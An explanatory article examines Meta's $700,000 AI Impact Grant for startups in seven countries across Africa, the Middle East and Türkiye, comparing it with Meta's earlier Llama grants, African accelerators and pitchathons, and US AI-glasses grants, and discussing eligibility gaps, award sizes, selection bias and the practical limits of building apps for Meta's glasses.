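# Meta's $700,000 AI Impact Grant and what it offers African startups

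## What Meta announced in Istanbul

In November 2026, Meta announced the AMET AI Impact Grant, a $700,000 fund for startups and developers in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. AMET is Meta's name for Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. Meta has not paid out any of the money yet and plans to start in 2027.

Meta presented the fund at its AMET AI and Wearables summit in Istanbul on 24 and 25 November. According to AfriqueITNews' *Meta débloque 700 000 dollars de subventions pour l'IA en Afrique* (2026), the money is for startups and developers who design products with Meta's AI tools and its wearables, which are mostly glasses. Meta also launched the AI Impact Hub, a training platform with which it hopes to reach more than five million people in three years.

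Camara (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, reported the same sum and the same countries on the evening of the summit's first day, but with two differences in wording that may matter. Camara writes that the money will be distributed from 2027 onwards, which would let Meta spread the $700,000 over several years, while AfriqueITNews reports only that the fund is planned for 2027. Camara also describes support for innovation in AI and connected devices generally, while AfriqueITNews specifies Meta's own. The narrower version is probably right, since Meta also tied earlier grants to its own products. But the terms are known through the press, and no Meta document setting them out appears to be available, so it is hard to tell the company's wording from a reporter's.

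### What building with Meta's tools could mean

A startup that receives an equity-free grant does not have to give up shares (equity), as it normally would with investors, or repay the money, as it would with a loan. Meta calls its fund a grant, so it is presumably equity-free, although AfriqueITNews does not mention this.

It is less clear which of Meta's AI tools count. A few years ago the obvious candidate would have been Llama, Meta's earlier family of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of it). Meta released Llama with open weights, meaning that it published the numbers the model had learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers could then run the model and adapt it, for example to a local language, without sending every request to Meta. Journalists often call this open source, as Hypertext's *Meta announces Llama Impact Grant for startups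 in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) did. Bizcommunity, a South African business news site, reported more than one billion Llama downloads.

Meta's current family of models is Muse. *Save the Date*, Meta's invitation to its 2026 developer conference, described the first of them, Muse Spark, as the start of a series "purpose-built for our products", so a startup in Lagos may not be able to download and run these models. However, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been arguing for open weights, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* connected that push with the launch of a new model, so some of Meta's newer models may be open. This affects a winner's costs and independence, because a firm that holds the weights pays for its own computing and keeps the model whatever Meta decides later, while a firm that uses a model on Meta's servers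 has to accept Meta's prices and rules.

The wearables are Meta's AI glasses, which look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses and carry the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They contain speakers, microphones and an AI voice assistant, and most models have a camera. In September 2026 Meta added an audio-only pair amid concern about wearers filming women and girls without their consent, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback* (2026).

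Meta's Device Access Toolkit lets outside developers build phone apps that use some of the glasses' functions. Meta first announced the toolkit in *News for Developers* in September 2025 and invited developers to apply for a preview. *AI GLASSES*, Meta's set of questions and answers for applicants to a separate American grant programme, explains that an app can play sound through the glasses' speakers and that the wearer can pause or stop a session by tapping the glasses, taking them off or folding them.

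The glasses are poorly suited to some business ideas. Meta told the American applicants that the glasses are consumer devices and do not support mobile device management, the software employers use to control many devices from one place. They also do not count as medical devices with the US Food and Drug Administration. A company that wanted to equip fifty nurses with them would run into both problems.

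AfriqueITNews writes of products that use Meta's AI tools and its wearables, which also leaves it unclear whether a product must use both. For example, a Kenyan firm that runs Llama on its own server to answer farmers' text messages would be using a Meta model but no glasses. The fund would exclude the firm on a strict reading, but the firm would be a natural candidate on a loose one, and no published rule settles the matter.

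### One fund, several national stories

Within days, news outlets were framing the same $700,000 differently for different readers. Whitehead (2026), in *Meta Announces $700,000 AI Grant and Learning Hub Covering Four African Countries*, counted only the African countries in the headline and gave the full total of seven in the summary. Camara's headline names Nigeria, though it ran on PressAfrik, a Senegalese site, and Senegal is not on the list. In South Africa, Bizcommunity's *Meta launches R12.2m AI funding initiative covering SA* gave the amount in rand. R12.2 million is the whole fund, at about 17.4 rand to the dollar, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for South Africa's share.

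The Turkish version makes the strongest claim about the announcement. *Meta announces entrepreneurship-focused investment plans for Türkiye* (Sırt, 2026) describes Meta as the latest American technology company to invest in the country, after Google and Apple, and reports the $700,000 grant as the news from the summit. "Investment" overstates the grant, since an investor usually gets a stake or builds something, and Türkiye shares this money with six other countries.

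Türkiye had a reason to pay attention to a Meta summit on wearables. Two months earlier, Meta had said it would start selling its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses there before the end of the year, though it had not yet named a price (Oral, 2026, *Meta'nın yapay zekâ gözlükleri Türkiye'ye geliyor*). The planned launch may have prompted Meta to seek out developers in Istanbul, though this is a guess. A company that wants people to wear its glasses has an obvious interest in local apps for them.

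These headlines are all true, but each outlet named only the part of the region where its readers live. The mix of countries matches a region Meta already uses for its own organisation (Bizcommunity has quoted a Meta director whose job title covers "Amet" public policy). The description "for African startups" is also incomplete, because only four of the seven countries are African. Startups in Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates can apply for the same money, while founders in other African countries, such as Ghana and Senegal, cannot.

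In this respect the new fund is narrower than the grant Hypertext reported in 2025, which was open to startups and researchers across Sub-Saharan Africa. Bizcommunity's report on that round included a health education app from Uganda and a Rwandan project that simplifies complex documents for people with learning difficulties. The 2026 list includes neither country, but it does include Egypt, which is outside Sub-Saharan Africa.

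Meta does not appear to have published how it will divide the fund, so the amount that will reach Africa is unclear. An equal split among the seven countries would give each $100,000, and the four African countries together $400,000, or 57% of the total. South Africa's share would be about R1.7 million of the full R12.2 million. Nobody has promised an equal split, and Meta may well not divide the fund by country at all. If it picks the best applications from the whole region, startups in Nairobi would compete with startups in Dubai and Riyadh, and the African share could be anything from nothing to the full sum.

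### What an applicant would need to know

A founder deciding whether to spend a month on a prototype for Meta's glasses needs more detail than the grant total and a list of countries. The table lists the main items as of early December 2026.

| Item | Public? | Why it matters to an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Award size | No | Decides whether the money pays for a few months of one developer's time or for a small team |
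| Number of awards | No | Sets the odds of winning |
| Eligibility | In part: startups and developers, seven countries, Meta's AI tools and wearables | Leaves open whether a project must use both, and whether a firm must have registered locally or reached a certain age |
| Deadline | No, only the year 2027 | Governs when to start building, and whether to wait |
| Selection | No | A jury that looks for social benefit will choose differently from one that looks for revenue or technical skill |
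| Ownership of the work | No | Meta could ask for rights to the code or for publicity, or for nothing |
| Reporting duties | No | Reports take up staff time, which weighs more on a firm of three people |

Some of these gaps are to be expected, because Meta announced a fund for the following year and did not open applications. It may publish the rest when it does. Meta was more specific about the 2025 Llama grant, whose amount ($20,000) and closing date (18 April) were public when it opened.

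The American programme for the glasses is the closer comparison, because it concerns the same devices. Meta's *Introducing AI Glasses Impact Grants to Advance Wearable Technology for Good* (2026) gave the number and size of the awards from the start: fifteen of $25,000 and ten of $50,000 for organisations that already used the glasses, plus five of $200,000 for developers with a new application. That adds up to $1.875 million. According to Meta's page for applicants, *AI Glasses Impact Grants*, the judges of the smaller awards wanted a plan for growth and proof that the organisation was actively using the glasses, and applications closed on 9 March 2026. For the $200,000 awards, Meta asked for strong technical skills and a clear idea for a consumer app.

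American applicants could use this information to decide whether to apply. Auganix's *Meta Names Grant Recipients for AI Glasses Impact Program in the US* later reported nearly 500 applications for thirty awards, so about one in seventeen succeeded. Meta said it had chosen recipients for demonstrated impact, scalability and relevance to areas where hands-free technology helps. If it also judges applicants to the AMET fund on demonstrated impact, firms in countries where the glasses have only just gone on sale, or are not yet sold, will struggle to show any impact with them.

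The earlier award sizes give a rough idea of how far $700,000 could go. At $20,000 each, Meta could make 35 awards, or five per country. At $25,000 it could make 28, and at $50,000 it could make 14, or two per country. At $200,000 it could make only three, with $100,000 left over, so at least four of the seven countries would get nothing. The 35 small awards would fund prototypes in every country, while the three large ones would each support a company for perhaps a year or more. The announcement is compatible with either approach. If Meta also pays for judging, travel or local partners out of the $700,000, there will be fewer awards.

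### Judging a fund that has not paid anyone

No one can measure a grant's effect before it has recipients, so any forecast for this one has to rely on other evidence. The announcement establishes what Meta promised and can later be held to. Meta's earlier grants and training programmes are a better guide to how much it actually pays, to whom, and whether anyone follows up. They are weak evidence that the money helped, because judges pick promising firms, which often do well without a prize (a selection effect). Case reports from companies that have built on Llama or the glasses can show that a product is feasible and where the difficulties lie, though companies seldom publicise their failures. Randomised trials avoid the selection effect by assigning grants or training by lottery, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the help. But they tested other programmes,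 often with different sums and kinds of business, so anyone applying the results to this grant has to argue that they carry over. Funding statistics can show whether $700,000 is large or small next to what startups in these countries already raise, but not what a firm would do with its share.

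## What Meta's earlier grants and academies record

Meta has offered grants to people who build on its AI models since October 2023, and in 2025 it began running contests for Sub-Saharan Africa. Individual prizes in those contests have ranged from $5,000 to $25,000. Every contest required entrants to use Meta's technology, and Meta usually ran them with a local partner, often a government ministry.

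### The Llama grants

The oldest programme, the Llama Impact Grants, was a worldwide contest for projects that used Llama in fields such as health, education and farming. It drew more than 800 applications from over 90 countries, according to Akintaro (2025), in *Meta announces Llama impact grant for Sub-Saharan African Startups, researchers*. Two of the finalists worked in Africa. Digital Green trained Llama further on agricultural data for its entry, Farmer Chat, a chatbot that advises small farmers in languages such as Swahili and Kikuyu. Jacaranda Health entered PROMPTS, which sends text messages to new and expectant mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Eswatini and runs an AI-supported help desk. Both are established organisations rather than new startups. Akintaro does not report what the global grants were worth, or whether either finalist won one.

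In March 2025 Meta and Data Science Africa, a non-profit network of researchers, opened the regional round that offered the $20,000 grant with the April deadline. Meta told applicants it would judge whether they had a convincing use for Llama, whether the project could reach many people, who was on the team, how they had handled ethics in the product's design, and whether the budget and timetable were realistic. News reports on Meta's later African contests contain no comparable list.

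In September Meta named five winners, bringing the round to $100,000, though Akintaro had written of a single winning proposal. *Meet the Winners of Meta* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) describes all five. Vambo AI, from South Africa, builds translation, transcription and search tools for more than 60 African languages. PropelMapper, also South African, helps agricultural advisers produce podcasts for individual farmers and uses satellite images to flag fields that need attention. Radease gives Nigeria's small medicine sellers health information over WhatsApp. The other two, the Ugandan and Rwandan projects that Bizcommunity reported on, were not ordinary startups. A lecturer at Makerere University leads the Ugandan project, and an adviser at GIZ, the German government's development agency, leads the Rwandan one. Meta had invited both researchers and startups to apply, but the new fund is for startups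 and developers, so a university team may not qualify.

The odds in that round cannot be calculated, because neither Data Science Africa's announcement nor Aimuengheuwa gives the number of applications. Both only quote a Meta director on "an incredible number of applications". Aimuengheuwa gives a total for the worldwide programme, but it is the same "over 800" that Akintaro had reported six months earlier, before the African round closed, so Meta had apparently not updated the count.

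### Four countries, twelve prizes

In June 2025 Meta launched the Llama Impact Accelerator in Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. An accelerator is a short, intensive course for young companies that usually ends with pitches to judges or investors. Participants had to develop their tools with Llama, according to Press Portal's *Meta Launches Open-source AI Accelerator Across SUB-saharan Africa* (2025). In each country Meta worked with ministries, public agencies, and local incubators and training firms. Its South African partners included the Department of Public Service and Administration and the Centre for Public Service Innovation, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025).

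More than 1,400 startups applied and Meta took 40, or about one in 35. For six weeks the 40 attended business sessions, technical workshops with Meta's engineers, and mentoring from investors and AI specialists. They then pitched at an event in their own country, where judges awarded $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000 to the top three. Adejumo (2025), in *Meta Awards $200K to 12 African AI Startups*, gives the combined prize money as $200,000. Oluka (2025), in *Meet Meta Llama Impact Accelerator Program Winners from SSA*, lists the same prizes but gives the total as $50,000, which is the amount for one country. The 12 winners were a little under 1% of applicants.

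The four national winners also competed for up to $100,000 more at a Meta summit in Dubai. They were MARMAR, a Nigerian electronic medical record; DPE, which runs public health messaging in Kenya; Kajou, which makes offline lessons for Senegalese community health workers; and eFama, a South African marketplace for small farmers.

Seven of the twelve prizewinners worked on health, fitness or training health workers. If the 2027 applicants do similar work, Meta's glasses will suit many of them poorly, because the glasses are not medical devices.

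Meta promised all 40 participants six months of further support, including business advice, early access to its tools and introductions to investors. For startups that won no prize, this was probably the most valuable part of the programme. The support would have ended around May 2026.

### Smaller prizes and bigger classes in 2026

In 2026 Meta launched national programmes called AI Academies in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Each offered free training to a large number of people and held a pitchathon, a contest in which startups present their products to judges. The cash prizes were much smaller than before. Kenyan startups competed for $10,000, down from $50,000 in 2025.

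The Nigerian academy had the most partners. Brand Times' *Meta, FMCIDE, 3MTT, and RAIN Collaborate to Elevate AI Innovation* lists the communications ministry, its digital talent scheme 3MTT, the national centre for AI and robotics, and the training company RAIN. Ten startups would pitch at GITEX Nigeria, a technology trade fair, on 3 September. The top two would each receive $5,000, $2,000 in credits for advertising on Meta's platforms, and a paid trip to the Istanbul summit. The call for applications in NextBillion's *AI Academy Nigeria* required teams to use Meta's AI technologies, but accepted "an early-stage AI idea" as well as a working product.

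RAIN was also to run a six-week bootcamp for developers, and anyone enrolled in 3MTT could take free online courses. Several teach Llama, including one on writing prompts for Llama 2 and 3, although Meta has since moved on to Muse.

In South Africa, Meta partnered with the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies. On the day applications closed, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI Academy looks to build on SA's AI talent* that ten startups with a prototype or "a clear product direction" would pitch in Johannesburg on 30 October. The two prizes were R82,293 each, almost certainly $5,000 converted into rand. Meta also offered a free eight-week online course, with enrolment open until January 2027.

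Nearly all the Meta staff whom journalists quote about these programmes work in public policy, the part of a company that deals with governments. The head of public policy for West Africa spoke for the Nigerian academy, the director for East Africa for the Kenyan one, and the head for Southern Africa for the South African one. Meta therefore plausibly wants good relations with ministries from these programmes, as well as developers for its products. This need not make the money less useful to a founder. But if a well-attended event and a large number of trainees are enough to satisfy both Meta and a ministry, as they may be, neither has much reason to check on the winners two years later.

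### The contest in Nairobi

The Kenyan pitchathon is the most thoroughly reported of the three. Meta's partner was This Is Digital, an accelerator and training company founded in 2025. The company claimed to have trained more than 800 people in over ten countries, according to *Meta, This Is Digital Launch AI Academy in Kenya* (Wakoba, 2026). Applications closed on 30 September, two weeks after that report, so startups had little time to build anything new for the contest.

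Ten startups pitched on 16 October at a Nairobi hotel, The Social House. Wakoba (2026), in *Meta Backs 10 Kenyan AI Startups With $10,000 Funding Pool*, describes each of them, though the headline is generous, since only two received money. Six worked in health or education:

- Neural Labs Africa was developing NeuralSight, a platform for reading medical scans remotely with the help of AI.
- Solivia Data was building solar-powered stations that sort patients by urgency without an internet connection.
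- O.C.A. was working on offline software to audit health insurance claims.
- Jackfruit Network was developing advisory tools for low-fee private schools.
- Utter Africa was building a communication aid, designed first for Kiswahili, for autistic children who do not speak.
- Me-Nasoma turned written material into speech in Kenyan languages.

The other four sold to businesses and professionals. TemboTrade was developing software to manage a small company's sales and stock, and JuaFlow connected customers' messages to a firm's management systems. HakiChain was building legal software that covers African law and cites its sources. Sawazisha AI used WhatsApp to match a business's transactions with its electronic tax invoices.

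The selection process had two rounds of pitches and five judges. Chinny Francis manages policy programmes for AI and wearables at Meta, and Gregory Wanjama is chief executive of This Is Digital, so the organisers held two of the five seats. The other judges were the founder of Kaara Works, an official from the state ICT department, and a data scientist who lectures at Strathmore University. Wakoba does not report how they scored the pitches or how many startups applied.

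Neural Labs Africa and Me-Nasoma won the first Meta AI Academy Pitchathon. Each won $5,000, or about 645,000 Kenyan shillings, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Tele-Radiology and Accessibility Startups Win Meta AI Academy Pitchathon*. Gacheri, in *Kenyan AI innovators win US$10,000 at inaugural Meta AI Academy Pitchathon*, named the same two winners. Each was also to receive advertising credits and an invitation to pitch in Istanbul on 24 November. The credits are worth less than the same amount in cash because a startup can spend them only on Meta's platforms, and a radiology company that sells to hospitals may have little use for them.

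The invitation may matter more than the cash, because Meta announced the $700,000 fund at the Istanbul summit. Winners of the national contests are natural candidates for the fund, and Meta's staff already know their work. However, as Wakoba describes them, the ten Kenyan products run on phones, computers and messaging apps, and none uses glasses. If Meta insists on wearables in 2027, the startups it has just found in Nairobi would have to build something new.

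### The American glasses grants

Meta's grants for AI glasses in the United States are the closest published model for the new fund. They consisted of 25 smaller awards for organisations that already used the glasses and five awards of $200,000 for app developers.

Meta's rules were stricter than those of the African pitchathons. According to Meta's answers to applicants, only companies and non-profits more than a year old could apply, which ruled out individuals and very new startups. Applicants for the smaller awards had to submit a budget and state what they expected the money to achieve. Several teams of Meta employees scored the applications, so outsiders had no formal say, unlike in Nairobi.

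Meta expected applicants for the $200,000 awards to have technical skill, expertise in the problem and an existing phone app with an established consumer audience. They also had to explain why the app needed glasses and how it would protect users' privacy. Meta promised the winners regular calls with its engineers. It also approached developers itself for these awards, which were by invitation only according to Meta's programme page. This makes the odds for everyone else slightly worse than the overall one in seventeen. If nearly all of the 500 or so applicants wanted one of the 25 smaller awards, about one in twenty succeeded.

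*Half of Meta's $1.9 Million Glasses Grant Fund* (Castillo, 2026) calculates that the five developers received $1 million and the other 25 organisations shared $875,000. This assumes Meta paid every award in full, although its programme page describes the larger ones as "up to" $200,000. Castillo argues that the larger half of the fund was a budget for acquiring developers, paid to companies that could bring their existing users to the glasses. The requirement for an established audience supports this reading. The smaller awards fit it less well, since eleven of them went to organisations that work on accessibility and independent living, including the Braille Institute of America.

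The recipients show what Meta considers a good use of the glasses. Agerpoint, a North Carolina company, is building an app to give farmers information about crop health while they walk their fields (Meta, 2026). The United Spinal Association is giving glasses to wheelchair users so they can record obstacles in parks and send the evidence to officials. Immerse, a language-teaching company with more than 200,000 learners, is adapting its app so people can practise while going about their day.

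An African startup could plausibly propose a project like Agerpoint's, since farming has been a theme of Meta's African grants from the start. It is harder to find a counterpart to Immerse's application among past winners. Most startups in the Nairobi contest were still developing their products, and few could have shown an established consumer audience. If Meta copies the American criteria for its larger awards, it will probably favour older companies, which may be more common in Dubai or Istanbul than among entrants to its African contests.

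### How many awards $700,000 could fund

The table divides the total that Whitehead and others reported by each of the main award sizes Meta has used.

| Award size | Where Meta used it | Awards from $700,000 | Per country, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | National pitchathons, 2026 | 140 | 20 |
| $20,000 | Grant with Data Science Africa, 2025 | 35 | 5 |
| $25,000 | First prize in the 2025 accelerator; smallest US glasses award | 28 | 4 |
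| $50,000 | Middle US glasses award | 14 | 2 |
| $200,000 | US award for app developers | 3, with $100,000 left over | Less than 1 |

Meta has often mixed award sizes, so the fund can also be compared with the cost of whole programmes. Two prizes of $5,000 in each of the seven countries would cost $70,000, a tenth of the fund. The accelerator's three prizes per country would cost $350,000, so Meta could run that contest twice, perhaps in 2027 and 2028, and reward 42 startups. A mix close to the American one, with two awards of $200,000, three of $50,000 and six of $25,000, would use the full $700,000 but produce only eleven winners across the seven countries.

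Meta's new $700,000 fund is larger than its African contests of 2025 and 2026 combined. The 2025 grant and accelerator together offered $300,000, plus up to $100,000 in Dubai, and the three pitchathons of 2026 added about $30,000. Under an equal split, however, the four African countries would receive $400,000, roughly what Meta had offered Sub-Saharan startups over the previous two years. A quarter of that would go to Egypt, which the regional contests of 2025 did not cover. The American glasses programme spent more than two and a half times the new fund's total in a single country.

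Meta's past grants in the region suggest awards of $10,000 to $25,000, which would mean between 28 and 70 winners. The emphasis on wearables suggests larger awards, because connecting an app to the glasses takes more work than calling a language model, and Meta offered up to $200,000 for it in the United States. A few large awards for apps and a greater number of small ones seem most likely, though this is a guess based on precedent.

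### What became of the winners

Seventeen African projects won money from Meta's two regional programmes in 2025. Neural Labs Africa is the easiest to follow. It came third in the accelerator in Kenya in November 2025 and won $10,000 for its radiology tools. Eleven months later it won another $5,000 at a contest in Nairobi, so it was still operating and still working on radiology. It is harder to tell whether the company has grown. As Wakoba noted, the Nairobi organisers did not disclose revenue, customers or scale of use for any of the ten finalists. Entering a $5,000 contest for early-stage startups could mean that it has few paying hospitals, but a founder with many might also enter a contest that offers money without taking shares.

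Vambo AI, the South African language company, seems to have moved on to a programme run by Google. In June 2026, *Fifteen African AI Startups Graduate From Google for Startups Accelerator* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on fifteen companies from eight African countries. iAfrica filed the article under Vambo AI's name, which suggests but does not prove that Vambo was one of them. According to Techarena (2026), 60% of the companies were profitable, average monthly revenue was $60,000, and together they had raised $1.1 million. These figures do not show how Vambo itself performed, since any one of the fifteen could earn almost nothing. They also cannot be credited to Meta's $20,000, which is about ten days' revenue for the average company in the group.

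Me-Nasoma won its prize only in October 2026, too recently for anyone to judge the effect. For the other fifteen winners of 2025, the prize announcements describe what each was building but give no numbers of users or customers, so even a later success would be hard to measure. For example, a report in 2027 that thirty hospitals were using MARMAR's medical records would show far more growth if the company had two hospitals when it won than if it had twenty-five.

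Meta's announcements of these programmes give the number of applications, countries, finalists and winners, but not how many earlier winners are still operating, what they earn or how many people use their products. Meta could have collected this information when the accelerator's six months of support ended. The American announcement is slightly more promising because one recipient, the disability charity Easter Seals Greater Houston, is running a pilot to study how the glasses help people with low vision, intellectual disabilities or age-related cognitive decline. The pilot could show whether the glasses are useful, but it would not evaluate the grants themselves.

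### Why success stories prove little

A full list of thriving winners would be weak evidence that the prizes helped, because of the selection effect: judges tend to pick startups that were already likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 140 of the accelerator's 1,400 applicants, or one in ten, would have been doing well two years later without any help. Judges with a reasonable eye for talent might give six of the twelve prizes to companies from that group. Two years later, half of the winners would be doing well, compared with about a tenth of the losers. The prize would seem to have made startups five times as likely to do well, even if the money had made no difference.

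The more prizes a company wins, the harder it is to tell what any one of them achieved. Neural Labs Africa's second award shows that another panel liked the company, but that panel may have been impressed by the first prize, or by the same qualities that won it. Google's accelerator also picks companies that look promising, so Vambo's apparent place there is weak evidence for the same reason. Meta openly chose its American recipients partly for "demonstrated impact", so they are likely to have successes to report whatever the grants achieve.

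The bias can also make a grant look less effective than it was. Judges who favour social benefit may choose projects that struggle to earn money, such as Radease's service for medicine sellers in poor neighbourhoods. Those winners could then have less revenue than the losers even if the grant helped them a great deal.

Meta could get a better answer from records it probably already has. Twenty-eight startups completed the 2025 accelerator without winning a prize. They received the same training and the same promise of support as the twelve winners, so comparing the two groups would at least separate the effect of the prize from that of the course. The judges' preferences would still distort the comparison, but less so if Meta compared only narrow winners with narrow losers. With about ten finalists per country, there are too few of these for a firm conclusion. The American programme is more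 suitable, since Meta's staff scored applications from a pool of nearly 500, and many just below the cut-off were presumably about as good as those just above. If the 2027 fund attracts as many applicants as the accelerator did, Meta could make the same comparison in Africa, provided it keeps the scores and contacts the losers as well as the winners.

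## What case reports show about building on Meta's products

Me-Nasoma, one of the two startups that won $5,000 in Nairobi, turns written material into speech in Kenyan languages. Suppose a similar company applied to the new fund in 2027 with a reading aid for blind people, who would put on Meta's glasses, hold up a letter from the bank and hear it in Kiswahili. The idea would meet even the strict version of Meta's product condition, because it needs the glasses and could run on one of Meta's models. It would probably also have appealed to the judges of the American contest, where Meta asked for a clear "why wearables" benefit, because a blind person walking with a cane has at most one free hand and would find it hard to aim a phone's camera at a page they can't see.

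### From the glasses to the phone

The reading aid would not run on the glasses. According to Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps*, outside apps run on an Android phone or an iPhone and draw on the sensors in the glasses from there. Meta's *Integration overview* (2026) divides the process into registration, permissions and a session. For the reading aid it would go roughly like this:

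1. The user opens the reading app on a phone and taps a button to connect the glasses. The phone switches to the Meta AI app, where the user confirms, and then switches back. This happens only once.
2. The first time the reading app wants the camera, the Meta AI app asks the user to allow it always, allow it once or refuse. The phone's own operating system asks about the microphone.
3. The user starts a session from the phone. The glasses can run only one session at a time, and some of their usual features stop working while it lasts.
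4. The app opens a video stream from the camera, and can take a still photo while the stream is running.
5. The company's own software finds the words in the picture and turns them into speech, on the phone or on a server. The toolkit delivers the picture but does not read it.
6. The phone plays the speech through the glasses' speakers over Bluetooth, much as it would with headphones.

The microphones send sound to the app in a single channel at 8 kHz, about the quality of an ordinary phone call. That should be enough for short commands such as "read it again", but it would be less suitable for dictating a reply to the bank, particularly in a language that speech recognition already handles badly.

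Video resolution is a harder problem. The documentation for version 1.0 of the toolkit lists three picture sizes, the largest of which is 720 by 1,280 pixels. If an A4 letter exactly filled the height of that picture, a lower-case "a" in 10-point type would be about seven pixels tall. Text-recognition software generally works best when characters are at least twice that height. In practice the letter will rarely fill the picture, and Meta warns that compression for the Bluetooth connection can make the image look worse than its nominal size suggests.

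The company could get around this by taking a still photo, which may be sharper, or by requesting fewer frames per second. Meta allows as few as two, and says a lower rate can reduce the quality lost to compression. A lower rate would hardly affect the reading aid, because a letter barely moves, but it would make an app that warns its user about traffic much less useful.

The limits Meta stated for American applicants would also affect the reading aid. Without mobile device management, a school for the blind with thirty pairs of glasses would have to manage each pair separately. Since the glasses are not a medical device in the United States, a company should think carefully before promoting the app for reading the dose on a medicine bottle, because a misread dose could hurt someone.

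Getting started is fairly easy because Meta supplies a sample app, instructions that AI coding assistants can follow, and a Mock Device Kit that simulates the glasses for developers who do not own a pair. A competent programmer could probably have a rough version working within days, although making it dependable for blind users would take much longer.

Releasing the app to the public is harder. When Meta opened the toolkit's preview, only selected partners could publish their apps (Meta, 2025). The preview lasted a year, and version 1.0 began rolling out on 30 September 2026. But according to that version's documentation, developers still cannot publish through Apple's App Store, because the way the toolkit connects to accessories would lead Apple to reject the app. In the meantime, companies can share their apps with invited testers. Apple's restriction matters less in Africa than in the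 United States, since most African smartphone owners use Android.

Meta also plans to list outside apps in the Meta AI app, where owners of the glasses could find them. According to Meta's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company will choose which apps appear and has not yet opened submissions. A grantee could finish the reading aid in 2027 and still have to wait for Meta to list it before most potential users could find it.

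### Where the glasses and the toolkit are available

Meta officially supports its glasses in only one of the four African countries, South Africa. Meta's *AI glasses supported countries* lists South Africa for the Ray-Ban and Oakley models, but not Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or Türkiye, although Meta has said that Turkish sales will begin before the end of 2026. When Meta announced its fund for AI and wearables in seven countries in late November, it supported the glasses in two of them, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

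This restricts developers as well as customers. Anyone can download the toolkit, but Meta gives its full capabilities only to developers in supported countries. Developers elsewhere cannot use the Wearables Developer Center, the website where companies manage their apps and invite testers. The Center also generates the identifiers an app needs to run outside developer mode, which is a setting for unfinished software.

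A company in Nairobi could still write the reading aid and try it on simulated glasses. It might get an imported pair to work in developer mode, though Meta does not promise this. But it could not use Meta's official testing system to send the app to fifty blind people in Kenya. The company would need that kind of trial most, because sighted programmers are poor judges of a reading aid for blind people.

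In South Africa the glasses went on sale on 26 November 2026, the day after the Istanbul summit ended. ITWeb's *Meta AI glasses enter South African market* (2026) lists starting prices from R8,399 (about $483) for the Oakley Meta HSTN to R10,599 for the Oakley Meta Vanguard, a sports model. Each of the two R82,293 prizes in the South African pitchathon would have bought nine of the cheapest pairs and left little for wages. A company with a $20,000 award could buy ten of those pairs to lend to testers and still have three quarters of the money.

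Even there, a developer should check which glasses the toolkit supports. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses that went on sale are mostly third generation, while Meta's answers to developers and the documentation for version 1.0 name the first and second generations. Meta adds new models as they become available, so it may add the third generation soon. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta Optics, which cost R8,999 in South Africa, look like the safer choice for a test because they appear in the documentation.

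South Africans also do not get all the software that Americans do. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Meta's smart glasses are officially coming to South Africa* that Meta's Muse AI agent would be available only in the United States. The reading aid might not need the agent, but a startup that planned a product around the agent would have no local users.

Be My Eyes, a well-known service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers over live video, already works on Meta's glasses. Its help page lists twenty countries where people can use it on the glasses. None is in Africa, and the United Arab Emirates is the only one the new fund covers. The fifteen languages listed include English and French but not Arabic, Kiswahili, Hausa or Zulu.

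This is encouraging for an African founder because nobody seems to have filled the gap for Kiswahili. But Be My Eyes also tells users that it is working with Meta on the timing for other countries. If an established partner has to wait for Meta's timetable, a three-person company in Nairobi should expect to wait too. The case is good evidence that a visual aid for blind people can work on the glasses, but it provides no evidence that such a product would pay for itself in Kenya, where the buyer would first need an imported pair.

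Meta may solve the problem by extending support to more countries before it makes its awards. It could also accept products that use its AI models without the glasses, or fund startups in Kenya and Nigeria to build for customers abroad. If it does none of these and still requires wearables, applicants in South Africa and the Emirates will have a large advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

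### Llama, Muse and who runs the model

The reading aid would also need a language model if it did more than read every word aloud. Many people would prefer to hear a short summary, such as that the bank needs to see their identity card by Friday, and to get the full text only if they ask.

Meta published the weights of its main Llama models, including Llama 2, the Llama 3 series and two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. When it released those two in April 2025, it also previewed a larger model, Behemoth, without publishing its weights. The Llama licence lets companies use the models commercially at no charge if they display the words "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's list of forbidden uses. A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, a condition that will not affect startups in Nairobi. Because of such restrictions,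 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not consider Llama open source.

The smallest Llama 3.2 models are designed to fit on a phone. The three-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common. The reading aid could use it to summarise a letter without an internet connection. Because this model handles only text, separate software would first have to recognise the words in the picture. Meta does not officially support Kiswahili in Llama 3.2 or Llama 4. With the weights, however, the company making the reading aid could train the model further on Kiswahili letters, much as Digital Green trained Llama on farming data for Farmer Chat.

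A founder who wants to use Muse has to check the exact version. Meta built Muse Spark for its own products, and in June it launched glasses whose assistant ran on the model from the first day (Meta, 2026). A company that wants to build on Muse Spark should plan to use it through Meta, on Meta's terms. If Meta publishes the weights of other Muse models, a startup could use them as it would Llama, subject to the licence.

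In a hypothetical example, one company rents a server for $600 a month to run an open model, while another pays a provider $0.002 for every letter its app reads. With 1,000 users who each read ten letters a month, the second company pays $20. Its bill would reach $600 only at 300,000 letters a month. The first company also needs someone who can keep the server running at night.

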